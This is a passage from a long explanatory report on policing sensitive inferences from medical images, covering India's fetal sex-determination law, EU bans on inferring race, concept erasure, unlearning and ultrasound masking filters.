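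If X-rays count, a product that reports each patient's race from a chest X-ray would be illegal, since race is on the list. An ordinary disease model would not be, even if a probe could recover race from its embeddings. On the think tank's reading, the ban depends on what a system is designed to infer, and a disease model sorts patients by disease. An auditor checking a lawfully acquired dataset for bias could probably rely on the labelling exception to add race labels with a probe.

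The list includes "sex life" but not sex or age, so the ban does not stop a company from selling a model that infers a patient's sex from an X-ray or a fetus's sex from a scan. Other European law may still apply to some inferences. The EU's data protection board considers that an inference about a sensitive trait can itself be sensitive personal data, which organisations may process only under limited conditions, such as explicit consent.

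India's rule on equipment depends on the machine's capabilities, while the European ban depends on the system's purpose. A rule against chest X-ray encoders "capable of detecting" race would cover almost all of them, since Glocker and colleagues could extract some information about race even from an encoder with random weights. A rule based on purpose would cover hardly any until somebody built a classifier for race. It is also open to evasion, and the Future of Privacy Forum raises the case of systems whose designers avoid explicitly inferring a trait but achieve much the same outcome.

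### What a ban needs in order to work

Supporters of a use-ban have to show that the authorities can detect violations, that the penalties outweigh the gains, and that the rules do not drive away people who use the technology lawfully. The first two conditions are connected. Let G be a doctor's profit from one illegal scan, p the chance that this scan leads to a conviction, and L what the conviction would cost the doctor. A doctor who cares only about money has a reason to obey if

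p × L > G

Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal scan earns 10,000 rupees and that one in 500 leads to a conviction. L must then exceed 5 million rupees. The maximum fine for a first offence is 0.2% of that, so nearly all the deterrence must come from prison and the loss of the doctor's licence. Raising p to one in 50 would cut the required loss to 500,000 rupees.

Raising p is difficult because the doctor wants the fee and the family wants the answer, so neither has a reason to complain. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud writes in the foreword to Phansalkar Joshi's handbook that the Act is hard to apply because the relationship between doctor and client is confidential, and that it has led to few convictions.

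One remedy is to send in a pregnant woman who pretends to want the forbidden test. Sushila Saroj, a member of the Lok Sabha, proposed such decoys in the 2002 debate, and Maharashtra still depends on them. IANS's *Maha govt forms task force for strict implementation of PC-PNDT Act* (2026) reports that the state has raised its reward for a successful decoy operation from 10,000 to 100,000 rupees. The tenfold increase suggests the old reward was too small to produce enough cases.

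Detection also depends on who may investigate. Every offence under the Act is "cognizable", which in Indian law normally means the police can investigate without a court order. But a court may hear a case only if an Appropriate Authority, or a person who has given that authority at least 15 days' notice, brings the complaint. High courts disagreed about what this meant for the police. In August 2026 the Supreme Court decided that the police cannot ordinarily open or investigate these cases, according to Open Magazine's *No FIR in Sex Determination Cases*. The Appropriate Authorities have to do it, so the chance of detection depends largely on how many staff they have and how hard they work.

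These methods would work poorly against inferring race from chest X-rays. A hospital can run a probe on stored embeddings without an accomplice or a patient in the room, so a decoy would have nobody to approach. A form for each scan would not help, because the hospital can infer race years after the X-ray. An inspector would have to find the probe or a list of its results.

The third condition can conflict with the first. India's strict rule on records makes violations easier to prove, but it also exposes honest doctors to prosecution for clerical mistakes. In the case Shrivastava describes, a doctor in Maharashtra faced criminal proceedings over errors and blanks in Form F, which he called technical and inadvertent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to stop the prosecution and left the facts for the trial. It relied on an earlier ruling that poor records are a "springboard" for the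 offence, and that proper records are often the authorities' only way to ensure that a clinic is not determining sex illegally.

The judges also credited regulation and awareness campaigns with improved sex ratios in Haryana and Punjab, and argued that this was no time to relax. The improved ratios alone do not prove that these measures caused the change. The doctor's complaint also raises a practical problem, because some doctors may stop scanning pregnant women if a blank on a form can lead to a criminal trial. Patients would then lose the medical benefits that the ban was designed to preserve.

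## The case for removing the capability from the model

A hospital that shares X-ray embeddings under a ban on inferring race has to trust every recipient to comply, because training a probe to predict race leaves little evidence for an inspector to find. Supporters of capability removal would rather remove the information about race from the embeddings so that the probe fails. If none remains, the gain G from breaking the rule is zero, and inspectors, decoys and fines aren't needed to deter violations.

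The idea of removing the capability comes from the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out for computer security in 1975. Work by He and colleagues applies the principle to a hospital that releases embeddings so that other centres can train software to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same embeddings can reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which is evidence of invasive treatment that the recipients have no authority to learn about. The hospital can transform the embeddings once, before release, to suppress this information, and then has less need to monitor how each recipient uses them.

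*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) connects the principle to purpose limitation, a rule in European data protection law that bars organisations from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. The rule depends on people obeying it, but an embedding that supported the authorised task "and nothing else" would enforce it automatically.

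Another argument for removal is that rules about purposes aren't enough on their own. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, point out that organisations must disclose what they use people's data for, but nobody can list everything a trained model has learned to recognise. Someone can also adapt the model to a new purpose after its owner has deleted the original data. However, they don't conclude that removal is the answer, because when they tried to remove an attribute, the models either lost accuracy on their main task or still leaked it.

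### How little can an embedding reveal?

Anyone who receives an embedding that supports a diagnosis can learn the diagnosis and whatever can be inferred from it. Stadler's team asked whether an embedding could reveal nothing more than this about any other attribute. They measured what an embedding reveals by how much it improves a guess. If guessing the most common diagnosis is right for 50% of patients, and a classifier that uses the embedding is right for 80%, the embedding has improved the guess by a factor of 1.6.

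Stadler and colleagues prove that the embedding will then improve an attacker's guess about some other attribute by about the same factor or more, even if the attacker already knows the diagnosis. The proof covers every method of producing embeddings. It assumes that an image never makes the diagnosis certain, which is reasonable for X-rays that radiologists can disagree about.

This rules out the promise of "nothing else" for any useful embedding. Hiding race or sex in particular might still be possible, because the attribute in the proof could be one nobody cares about. Supporters of removal can therefore aim to remove a list of named attributes, as all the methods below do. But this requires someone to foresee what recipients might look for and collect labelled examples of it, whereas a law can forbid an inference "by any means whatsoever" without either step.

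### Training the encoder against a rival

Attribute suppression means training a model so that its embeddings carry less information about an attribute. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, did this by pairing the encoder with a rival network that predicts the attribute from the embedding. Each network has a loss, a number that goes up as its predictions get worse. In a common form of the method, the encoder minimises

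task loss − λ × rival's loss

The minus sign means that the encoder benefits when the rival does badly. Training repeats three steps:

1. The encoder turns a batch of X-rays into embeddings.
2. The rival predicts each patient's race from the embeddings, compares the predictions with the labels, and adjusts its own weights to lower its loss.
3. The encoder and the disease classifier adjust their weights to lower the combined quantity, either by improving the diagnosis or by making the rival's predictions worse.

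The developer chooses λ according to how much diagnostic accuracy they will give up to suppress the attribute. If the attribute has two equally common values, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Encoder A has a task loss of 0.30, but the rival model predicts the attribute from its embeddings with a loss of only 0.20, so the embeddings reveal a lot about the attribute. Encoder B has a slightly worse task loss of 0.35, but the rival can do no better than guessing from its embeddings. Training minimises the task loss minus λ times the rival's loss. With λ = 1, this total is 0.10 for A and −0.34 for B, so training favours B. With λ = 0.05, it is 0.29 for A and about 0.32 for B, so training favours A.

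The two networks have to improve at a similar pace. Edwards and Storkey explain that the encoder gets only a weak signal about what to change if the rival is too good, and a useless one if the rival is too bad. They usually updated the two networks in turn, but they also considered pausing the rival when its accuracy rose above about 90% and pausing the encoder when the rival's accuracy fell below about 60%.

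When the adversary used in training predicts the forbidden attribute no better than chance, that shows only that this particular network has failed. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may still succeed. Song and Shmatikov found this when they re-examined an earlier team's method. That team had tested suppressed embeddings with a linear classifier, which was weaker than the adversary used in training. Song and Shmatikov attacked with a network as strong as that adversary and recovered considerably more information about the attribute.

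The rival network also needs labelled examples of every group it must tell apart. Song and Shmatikov trained networks to recognise gender, each using photographs of faces of only one race. A second network could still infer race correctly from the embeddings of new faces about 61 to 62% of the time, against 43% for always guessing the most common race. No known technique could have suppressed race here, because the training data contained no racial differences for a rival network to learn.

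Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026), in *Stride-Net*, apply the method to chest X-rays. Their network divides each image into patches, picks out the patches that best match the disease label and passes them to a disease classifier. It also passes them to two networks that predict race or gender, one of which acts as the rival. A technique called gradient reversal flips the rival's training signal before it reaches the encoder, so the change that would help the rival becomes a change that hurts it. The full formula is

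disease loss + α × alignment loss + β × predictor's loss − γ × rival's loss

The alignment loss keeps the chosen patches close in meaning to the disease label. The last two terms seem to conflict, because the encoder's loss falls both when the ordinary predictor becomes more accurate and when the rival becomes less accurate. Unless the software blocks the ordinary predictor's training signal from reaching the encoder, the amount of suppression depends on the balance between β and γ.

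Rashid and colleagues mainly report accuracy and how even it is across groups. Both can improve while a new probe still detects race, so these results do not show that the model has lost the capability.

The same idea can work on the image instead of the embedding. *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Ziabari, 2026) uses a generative network to edit the X-ray at eleven strengths, and a separate network to check what attribute information remains. A hospital that released only edited images would also limit what recipients could infer with their own models. At medium strength, though, the checking network could still recognise sex with an AUROC of about 0.80.

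### Erasing a concept from finished embeddings

Adversarial training requires access to the encoder, which many hospitals don't have. Concept erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and transforms the embeddings it produces. The best-known version is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023).

LEACE is designed to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from an embedding better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every group has the same average embedding. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so its average score for women equals its score on women's average embedding. If women and men have the same average embedding, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score, and its predictions can't have a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

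Many transformations would equalise the averages, including one that replaced every embedding with zeros. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

- x is a patient's embedding and μ is the average over all patients, so x − μ is how far the patient is from the average.
- W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Statisticians call this whitening.
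- P keeps only the part that lies along directions correlated with the attribute. With two groups there is at most one such direction.
- W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The formula thus isolates the part of the embedding that is linearly related to the attribute and subtracts it from the original.

Suppose that half the patients are women and half are men, and each embedding has two numbers. The women average (0.6, 0) and the men (−0.6, 0). Over all patients the covariance is the identity, which means that both coordinates have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The overall average μ is (0, 0), and W changes nothing because the embeddings already vary equally in every direction. The groups differ only in their first coordinate, so P keeps that coordinate and sets the other to zero. Subtracting the result gives

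r(x₁, x₂) = (0, x₂)

Erasure moves a woman at (1.1, 0.4) and a man at (−0.9, 0.4) to the same point, (0, 0.4). Before erasure, the first coordinate had a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 within each sex. If it followed a bell curve within each sex, it would have predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.86. After erasure, it is 0 for everyone, and both groups average (0, 0). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that when embeddings have a mean of zero and this kind of covariance, LEACE reduces to a simpler method that some researchers use to steer generative models.

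The formula also removed everything else in the first coordinate. If an enlarged heart shifted patients along that coordinate too, the embedding has lost that evidence.

LEACE is practical because it requires one calculation instead of a training run. The hospital needs attribute labels only for the patients it uses to fit the formula, and can then apply it to anyone. Developers with access to the model can apply LEACE after every layer, a procedure that Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing.

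The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the formula. He and colleagues show that on new patients the remaining difference between the group averages tends to grow with the number of coordinates and shrink with the number of patients used for fitting. Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on individual images but tested it on each patient's average embedding, and they suggest this mismatch as one reason their linear probe still beat chance.

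### What a linear guarantee misses

Suppose erasure leaves one number in the embedding. It is −1 for half of the women, +1 for the other half and 0 for every man. Both sexes average 0, so the embedding is linearly guarded. A linear probe that ranks patients by this number puts half of the women above the men and half below, for an AUROC of 0.5. But the number's absolute value is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so it separates the sexes perfectly.

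A small neural network can easily learn the absolute value, a nonlinear function, which explains how a network could still recognise sex almost perfectly in the embeddings that Askari and Golnari had treated with LEACE. He and colleagues advise hospitals worried about attackers using such networks to choose nonlinear erasure, or to add controls outside the embedding, such as access restrictions and data use agreements. These controls would bring back some of the policing that removal was meant to avoid.

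Nonlinear erasure has to remove every statistical relationship between the embedding and the attribute. Some early methods computed extra features, such as squares and products of the coordinates, and then applied linear erasure to the enlarged set. This protects against linear probes of those features but not against a network that combines them nonlinearly.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a more general measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. It measures how strongly smooth functions of the embedding correlate with smooth functions of the attribute. In the example above, the square of the remaining number would reveal the relationship. If the family of functions is rich enough, a value of zero means that the embedding and the attribute are statistically independent, so no attacker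 could do better than guessing.

No formula yields such an embedding directly, so Obliviator approaches it in rounds. In each round, it trains a small network to reduce the embedding's dependence on the attribute while preserving its dependence on the original embedding and, if available, the task labels. It then rearranges the result to make the useful information, but not the attribute, easier to find, and passes it to the next round.

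Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on language model embeddings, trying to erase gender from those of short biographies and race from those of social media posts. They used several nonlinear classifiers to try to recover the attributes, recorded the highest accuracy, and continued erasing until it was close to the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. With BERT embeddings, the best earlier method had left the classifiers' accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above that level.

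These results show that nonlinear erasure can defeat a range of attackers, but none of the tests used medical images. When Akbari and colleagues made race and the task label more closely related in the data, erasing race reduced accuracy on the task by more. Erasure could therefore be harder in medicine, where many diseases are more common in some groups of patients than in others.

### The limits of perfect erasure

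*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of an embedding can survive if the erasure leaves no trace of the attribute. Let X be the original embedding, Z the erased one and A the attribute. Erasure is perfect if I(Z; A) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In that case

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the information left in the embedding for someone who already knows the attribute. Suppose there are only four embeddings, all equally common, for a healthy woman, a sick woman, a healthy man and a sick man. They carry two bits, one for sex and one for health. Perfectly erasing sex can keep one bit, for instance by giving all healthy people one embedding and all sick people another.

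The method in the paper reaches the limit only when each embedding in one group can be matched with an equally common embedding in the other. Without such a match, perfect erasure is still possible, but it destroys more information. The theory also assumes a finite list of possible embeddings with known frequencies. The researchers had to estimate the frequencies for real embeddings, and they suspect that this reduced accuracy somewhat.

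A more serious difficulty for medicine is that the theoretical limit measures the amount of information, regardless of its usefulness. With the earlier disease, which affects 70% of women and 30% of men, giving all healthy patients the same embedding would reveal something about sex, because most of them are men. The only one-to-one match that hides sex pairs sick women with healthy men (70% of each sex) and healthy women with sick men (30% of each sex). This match reaches the limit, but the erased embedding reveals nothing about who is sick.

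Even if an eraser keeps some diagnostic information, diagnoses based on the erased embedding must be wrong for some patients when disease rates differ by sex. Any yes-or-no diagnosis based on an embedding that is independent of sex must be positive equally often for women and men. If 70% of women and 30% of men have the disease, the diagnosis must be wrong for at least 20% of patients on average, assuming equal numbers of women and men. No algorithm can avoid these errors, because they follow from requiring that the embedding reveal nothing about sex.

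LEACE requires less, since only the averages have to match, but He and colleagues prove that a similar conflict remains. Suppose a disease score is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. It averages 0.7 for women and 0.3 for men, which violates linear guardedness. Lowering every woman's score by 0.4 makes the averages equal. Sick women now score 0.6 and sick men 1, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell the sexes apart. Whenever a disease and an attribute are associated, linear guardedness means accepting either this kind of conditional leakage or the loss of the linear signal for the disease.

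He and colleagues therefore propose a variant, Task-Conditional LEACE, that equalises the groups' average embeddings separately among patients with the disease and among patients without it. This leaves in place the difference between the groups that the diagnosis implies. The hospital needs labels for both the disease and the attribute to fit the formula, but can then apply the same formula to every patient without knowing either.

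Erasing sex within each diagnosis fits least privilege better than erasing it globally, because recipients are entitled to the diagnosis and whatever follows from it. But it offers weaker protection, because anyone who receives the embeddings can still guess sex from the diagnosis. Within each diagnosis, the guarantee again covers only linear predictors.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it loses a piece of knowledge or a skill. The developer collects a forget set of examples that the model should no longer handle and a retain set of examples that it should. A simple version continues training to minimise

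loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

Unlearning trains the model to perform worse on the forget set, the data it is meant to forget, while preserving its performance on everything else. The objective resembles that of adversarial training, but it requires the model's own answers to get worse rather than an adversary's.

Making the answers as bad as possible would backfire for an attribute with two values, because a model that is always wrong about a patient's sex reveals it to anyone who reverses the answer. The developer has to stop raising the loss when it reaches the level of random guessing, which was 0.69 in the earlier example.

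Medical researchers have mainly developed unlearning to delete patients' data. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can require an organisation to erase a person's records, and retraining a large model without them is expensive. In *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025) built a test called MedForget from real chest X-rays and reports, assigned to eight invented hospitals with 64 patients. They trained a model on the records and then tried to make it forget a quarter of them, at the level of a hospital, a patient, a single examination or one section of a report.

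It is hard to delete one record without damaging similar ones. Wu and colleagues found that methods based on further training preserved the model's general medical skill but left many of the details they were meant to delete. More aggressive methods that directly edited the weights removed more but also did more damage. Their own method, CHIP, compares the target record with related records the model should keep, and removes only the directions in the weights that are specific to the target. It achieved the widest gap between performance on retained and forgotten records.

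### Forgetting a record, a fact or an ability

The word "forgetting" covers three different goals:

| What the model should lose | Example | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| A record | One patient's X-ray and report | The model behaves as if it had never trained on them |
| A fact | The name of the hospital an X-ray came from | The model can't give the answer, however a user words the question |
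| An ability | Telling a patient's sex from an X-ray | On new patients, no probe does better than guessing from the diagnosis |

MedForget tests whether a model has forgotten particular records, mostly through factual questions such as which hospital an image came from or what a report said. It then repeats the questions with different wording and a slightly different view of the image. *AMNESIA* (2026) does much the same for text, with 70,560 questions based on the notes of 8,820 patients. Half of the questions ask for a stated fact and half require clinical reasoning. *AMNESIA* can also test whether a model has forgotten all the patients with a particular disease, which is different from forgetting how to recognise the disease.

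*Erase to Retain* (2025) seems closer to removing an ability, because it makes a network unable to outline skin lesions in a chosen set of images. But the network must still outline lesions accurately in other images. None of these three projects is designed to stop a model from inferring sex or race from a new patient's image.

Erasing an attribute from a model's embeddings doesn't remove the influence of individual patients' records. Askari and Golnari trained 200 small classifiers, each on a random half of their patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell which patients a classifier had trained on. For the type of classifier most vulnerable to this attack, the attacker's AUROC was 0.907 before they used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the embeddings, and 0.913 afterward. A hospital that has to remove both attributes and patient records therefore needs a separate procedure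 and test for each.

Removing an ability is the hardest of the three because every new image supplies the evidence again. Once a report has been removed from a model, new X-rays can't restore it, but they will contain as much information about sex as the old ones did. The developer has to keep this information out of the embedding for every future patient while preserving whatever the diagnosis needs.

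Developers also have nothing obvious to delete. When they want to remove a record, the ideal result is a model trained from scratch without it. But a disease model is usually trained without sex or race labels, so retraining it without them changes nothing. Leaving out whole groups of patients doesn't work either, as Glocker's team found when they trained only on White patients.

A developer could still try unlearning on a model that answers questions, using a forget set of X-rays paired with questions about the patient's sex. This might change the answers without changing the underlying embeddings, and further training might restore the ability. An encoder that returns only embeddings gives no answers about sex, so unlearning has no loss to increase until somebody attaches a sex classifier. Unlearning then becomes adversarial training against that classifier, and the result again depends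 on how strong the classifier is.

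## The case for filtering what the device shows

Removing an attribute such as sex from a model can also remove information needed for diagnosis. Supporters of filtering accept that the scanner or model can reveal the forbidden attribute and try only to keep it off the screen. The doctor still sees everything else in the image, and nobody has to work out how a network represents the attribute.

A filter can also allow exceptions. Borundiya and colleagues wanted theirs to hide the fetus's sex from everyone "except an authorized medical practitioner". Doctors sometimes need to know the sex. K. Prabhakar Reddy, a past president of the Indian Radiology and Imaging Association, cites certain congenital anomalies and disorders of sexual development as examples in South First's *When ultrasounds go 8K, India's sex-selection ban faces new test* (2026). A model that had lost the ability to recognise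 sex could not help doctors determine it in these cases. But a doctor who can switch the filter off can also tell the family, so the exception still requires rules governing what doctors do.

### More scans in more places

In India, the main argument for filtering is that it could widen access to scans. The PCPNDT Act restricts who may own a scanner, who may operate it and where, because almost any scanner can show fetal sex. If filtering hid the fetus's sex from the operator, the state could let technicians scan women in towns and villages that have no radiologist.

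The Association of Healthcare Providers of India, which says it represents nearly 15,000 hospitals, has asked the leading ultrasound manufacturers for a machine that hides the sex of the foetus. Its director general, Girdhar Gyani, said in ThePrint's *Ultrasound that doesn't reveal sex of foetus in the works* that he expected masking software to reduce deaths among mothers and infants, and to let trained technicians make up for the shortage of radiologists. India has about 20,500 registered radiologists, and places without a qualified specialist can't offer pregnant women a scan at all.

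The rules also affect patients who aren't pregnant. Harsh Mahajan, a radiologist in Delhi, told ThePrint that perhaps 10% of ultrasound scans involve a pregnancy, and that much of the rest are for heart and intensive care. Hospitals must still register every machine in advance, whatever they use it for. The head of a hospital near Delhi said that several attempts to exempt centres that do no obstetric work have failed.

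The article's headline says that the machines are "in the works", but the article reports only the request and mentions no prototype or manufacturer that agreed. The request seems to have led to nothing so far. In February 2026, South First reported that India still permitted no diagnostic AI for ultrasound. In June, an article in The Hindu was still arguing for single-purpose AI scanners, according to SuperKalam's *Revisiting India's ultrasound laws* (2026), a summary for civil service exam candidates.

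A working filter might not be enough to loosen the rules. SuperKalam notes that the high-frequency probes doctors use to look for cancer can't show fetal sex, yet the Act restricts them like any other scanner. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to expect an exemption for a scanner that could show fetal sex but filters it out.

The wording of the Act is another obstacle. A masked scanner still forms the complete image before covering part of it, so it is arguably still "capable of detecting" fetal sex and off limits to unregistered buyers. Officials also read the supply rule broadly. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Manufacturers Responsibility*, a notice to the industry, forbids companies to rent or supply such machines to unregistered users, even free of charge, which covers the lending that section 3B leaves unclear. The hospitals would therefore need a change in the rules as well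 as the software to get the access they want, and regulators would need a way to certify that a filter works.

### Blocking whole frames

Indian engineers have been interested in a software solution for at least a decade. *IIT Scientists to develop software to regulate sex determination* (Singhania, 2016) reported plans at the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of public engineering universities. In 2019, Lakra, Kumar and colleagues, a team from the institute in Madras and a local medical college, published a test of one approach in *Deep-Learning based Identification of Frames Containing Foetal Gender Region*. They trained a network to pick out the frames of an ultrasound video that show the genitals, so that a scanner could blank them out as they arrived. Most frames should pass untouched, since fetal sex is visible in only one region and from certain angles.

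The team recorded routine scans of 50 women who were 12 to 20 weeks pregnant. They chose this period because fetal sex becomes visible at 12 weeks and India's legal limit for abortion was then 20 weeks. A physician labelled the 21,612 frames, 28% of which showed the genital region. A network trained on such uneven data can score well by labelling nearly every frame harmless, so the team added flipped and rotated copies of the revealing frames until both groups were the same size. They then split the data into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four.

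Together, the five rounds gave these results:

| | Network blocks the frame | Network lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Genitals visible | 4,236 | 1,791 |
| Genitals not visible | 1,773 | 13,812 |

The network let through roughly three in ten revealing frames. The paper's text gives a recall, the share of revealing frames caught, of 82.73%, but its tables contradict this. They show that the network caught 4,236 of 6,027 revealing frames, or 70%, and that the average over the five rounds was 69%. The reported F1 score, which combines recall with the share of blocked frames that were revealing, is 69.57. This fits a recall of about 70%, whereas a recall of 82.73% would have given an F1 score of about 76.

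Lakra and colleagues also report an accuracy of 83.56%, but 72% of the frames were harmless, so a program that never blocked anything would have scored 72%.

The network also blocked 11% of the harmless frames. In one of them, it seems to have mistaken the umbilical cord for female genitals. Among the frames it missed, one had low contrast and another showed an organ that did not look attached to the body. Even a correct block can hide other anatomy the doctor needs to see, because it blanks the whole frame.

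### Covering only the region

Borundiya's team tried to hide only the genital region and keep the rest of the frame visible. They used an object detector, a network that draws a box around what it has been trained to find, and painted over the box. No public collection of suitable medical images existed, so they gathered 1,011 pictures from two pregnancy forums and added 2,609 harmless images from a research collection. The best of the nine detectors they compared found 85.5% of the genital regions in the test images. With its settings adjusted, it wrongly covered something about six times per 1,000 images.

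These results probably overstate the detector's accuracy. The team kept only sharp, good-sized forum pictures, whereas a live scan contains many poor frames. The revealing and harmless images also came from different sources, so the detector may have partly learned to tell forum pictures from hospital ones. That would make false alarms look rarer than they would be on a single scanner.

The team also left out all images of the thigh bone because some of them showed the genital region. A mask is most likely to interfere with a doctor's work in this view. Mohammed Zeeshan Ali, a radiologist who spoke to South First, says the probe sometimes comes close to the genitals while measuring the thigh bone, a routine check on growth. The low rate of false alarms therefore doesn't show how often a mask would spoil that measurement.

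The medical expert who could name the sex in only 5 of 100 images processed by the masking system later saw the same images without masks. Borundiya and colleagues compared the two rounds and calculate that masking reduced the expert's success at recognising boys by 88% and girls by 97%. The expert never succeeded when the mask was in place, so the system's failures came from the detector rather than the mask. The team warns that the results are a demonstration and don't indicate how the system would perform in a clinic.

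A mask can also leak information through its shape or position. The team made every box square so that its outline would not differ between boys and girls. But their labelling instructions centred the box on the edge of the genitals for girls and put the tip of the penis near the box's edge for boys, so the box's position relative to the legs may differ slightly between the sexes. The expert gained no information from this in the test, but a network trained on thousands of masked images might.

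On video, the mask occasionally flickered off for a frame, so the team tried two remedies on four short clips. The first kept the last mask in place for a few frames after the detector lost the region, which cut misses by 56%. The second compared each new frame with the last one in which the detector had found the region and kept the mask if the two were similar enough, which cut misses by 85%. Neither remedy can help before the first detection, because there is no mask to keep.

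### From one frame to a whole scan

Hiding the sex in most frames is not enough, because one clear view can reveal it. Let m be the chance that the filter misses a revealing frame and n the number of revealing frames in the scan. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one frame gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

A recall of 0.855 means that the miss rate, m, is 14.5%. With ten revealing frames, the filter has a 0.855¹⁰, or about 21%, chance of catching them all, so the chance that at least one leaks is about 79%. Cutting misses by 85% lowers m to about 2.2%.

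| Filter | Misses per revealing frame | Leak in 10 frames | Leak in 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakra and colleagues, whole frames | 29.7% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Borundiya and colleagues, mask alone | 14.5% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| The same mask, held between similar frames | 2.2% | 20% | 89% |

To keep the chance of a leak below 1% over 100 revealing frames, a filter could miss only about one frame in 10,000. That is more than 200 times better than the best figure in the table.

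The 85% improvement comes from four video clips and the 14.5% from still images, so multiplying them gives only a rough guess at how a complete system would behave.

More importantly, real frames aren't independent. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses one will often miss the next. If ten frames were identical, the filter would catch all ten or miss all ten, and the chance of a leak would be 14.5% instead of 79%. But the leak would then last for all ten frames, giving the viewer more time to see what the filter missed.

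The evidence on how much misses cluster is mixed. Borundiya's team saw no long gaps in the videos they tried, only occasional bare frames, which suggests the misses were fairly scattered. In the Madras study, recall varied from 61% to 78% depending on which part of the data the team tested, so some women's scans were probably much harder for the network than others.

A single frame that the filter misses won't always reveal the sex. It may be blurred, or pass too quickly for a relative watching the screen. An operator can get around both problems by freezing or recording the picture, or by tilting the probe and trying again. Each new angle gives the detector another chance to fail, so the assumption of independence is most realistic for the operator, whom the filter most needs to stop.

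Even an imperfect mask may be worth having in an honest clinic, because it would make accidental disclosure to a family less likely and the sonographer wouldn't have to steer the probe away. The hospital association is asking for more than this, since its plan would give scanners to people who aren't yet legally allowed to use them.

### A network that hides the genitals can find them

A detector must locate the genital region to cover it. If the software didn't paint over the box that the detector draws around the region, the same program would show where the region is.

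A detector that masks the genitals in ultrasound images would also be useful to somebody building an automatic sex classifier. The classifier that Kaplan and colleagues tested needed a radiologist to find the genitals first, and a masking detector could take over that step. Neither Lakra's nor Borundiya's network predicts fetal sex, but combining one of them with a classifier could produce a system that does, without needing anyone who can read an ultrasound image.

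How serious this is depends on who would use the detector. Trained sonographers don't need its help, but an untrained person in one of the covert networks that Mishra and Jain describe might. A manufacturer can reduce the danger by keeping the detector's weights inside the scanner, but a research team that publishes its weights so that others can check a masking system also releases the detector. Even a sealed system gives an untrained operator some help, because a black square appears when the probe is aimed at the right spot.

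### Returning a measurement instead of a picture

A mask hides only what the detector recognises as forbidden, so the user sees the sex when the detector misses it. A device could instead hide the whole picture and return only approved results. If its software failed to interpret a scan correctly, the user would get no answer or a wrong measurement, but would not learn the sex.

Research on blind-sweep ultrasound has shown that part of this is possible. The operator moves the probe across the abdomen along set paths, without searching for a view or interpreting the image, and a network computes the result from the recorded video. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* describes a study published in July 2026 by Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues. They took a network trained on earlier sweeps, adjusted it with data from 120 people in Chicago,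 and tested it on 192 others there and 193 in Nairobi, all between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant.

The five operators had never used ultrasound before. The network's estimate of gestational age was off by 4.2 days on average, against 4.5 days for the standard clinical assessment. This was well within the one-day margin the team had set in advance for counting the network as no worse than the standard. The average error was almost the same in Chicago (4.1 days) and Nairobi (4.3 days).

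The system rejected 7.9% of sweeps by operators in Chicago, who had received a handout, spoken instructions and a short demonstration. It rejected 1.8% in Nairobi, where operators had six hours of practical training. The sites differed in other ways too, but a few hours of practice may be all a beginner needs.

An earlier study used hardware closer to what a village clinic could afford. The University of North Carolina School of Medicine's list of 2024 publications describes it as a test of a cheap, battery-powered probe with the AI built in. AONL's *AI tool accurately estimates gestational age* gives the results for 400 pregnant people in Zambia and North Carolina. Estimates by beginners with the cheap probe were off by 3.2 days on average, and those by sonographers with a full-sized machine were off by 3.0.

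The developers' main aim is to give more people access to prenatal ultrasound. Lanquist (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, presents Google's work this way, and a research partner quoted by Google Health says half of all pregnancies worldwide go without prenatal ultrasound. The studies tested how well beginners can date a pregnancy, but not whether a determined operator could access the video. An operator who doesn't need to look at the image may still be able to see it. To sell such a device in India, a manufacturer would have to remove the display, process the video inside the device and prevent anyone from copying it.

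If that worked, the device would fit the Indian argument better than a masked scanner. A blind-sweep device interprets the ultrasound images for a technician who can't, which masking doesn't do. The hospitals hope to make up for missing radiologists, and that depends on interpretation at least as much as on secrecy.

A filtered device keeps doctors from seeing anything it isn't built to report. GHL's *AI-enabled obstetric ultrasound (OBUS)* (2025) lists the results available from a set of prototypes developed with the Gates Foundation: gestational age, the baby's position, its estimated weight and whether there are twins. These results matter a great deal for a safe birth, but none of them would show a malformed spine, and the Indian Parliament kept ultrasound legal largely so that doctors could find such malformations. Developers would have to train and test a separate model for each extra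 finding, while a radiologist with a full image can notice something nobody thought to look for.

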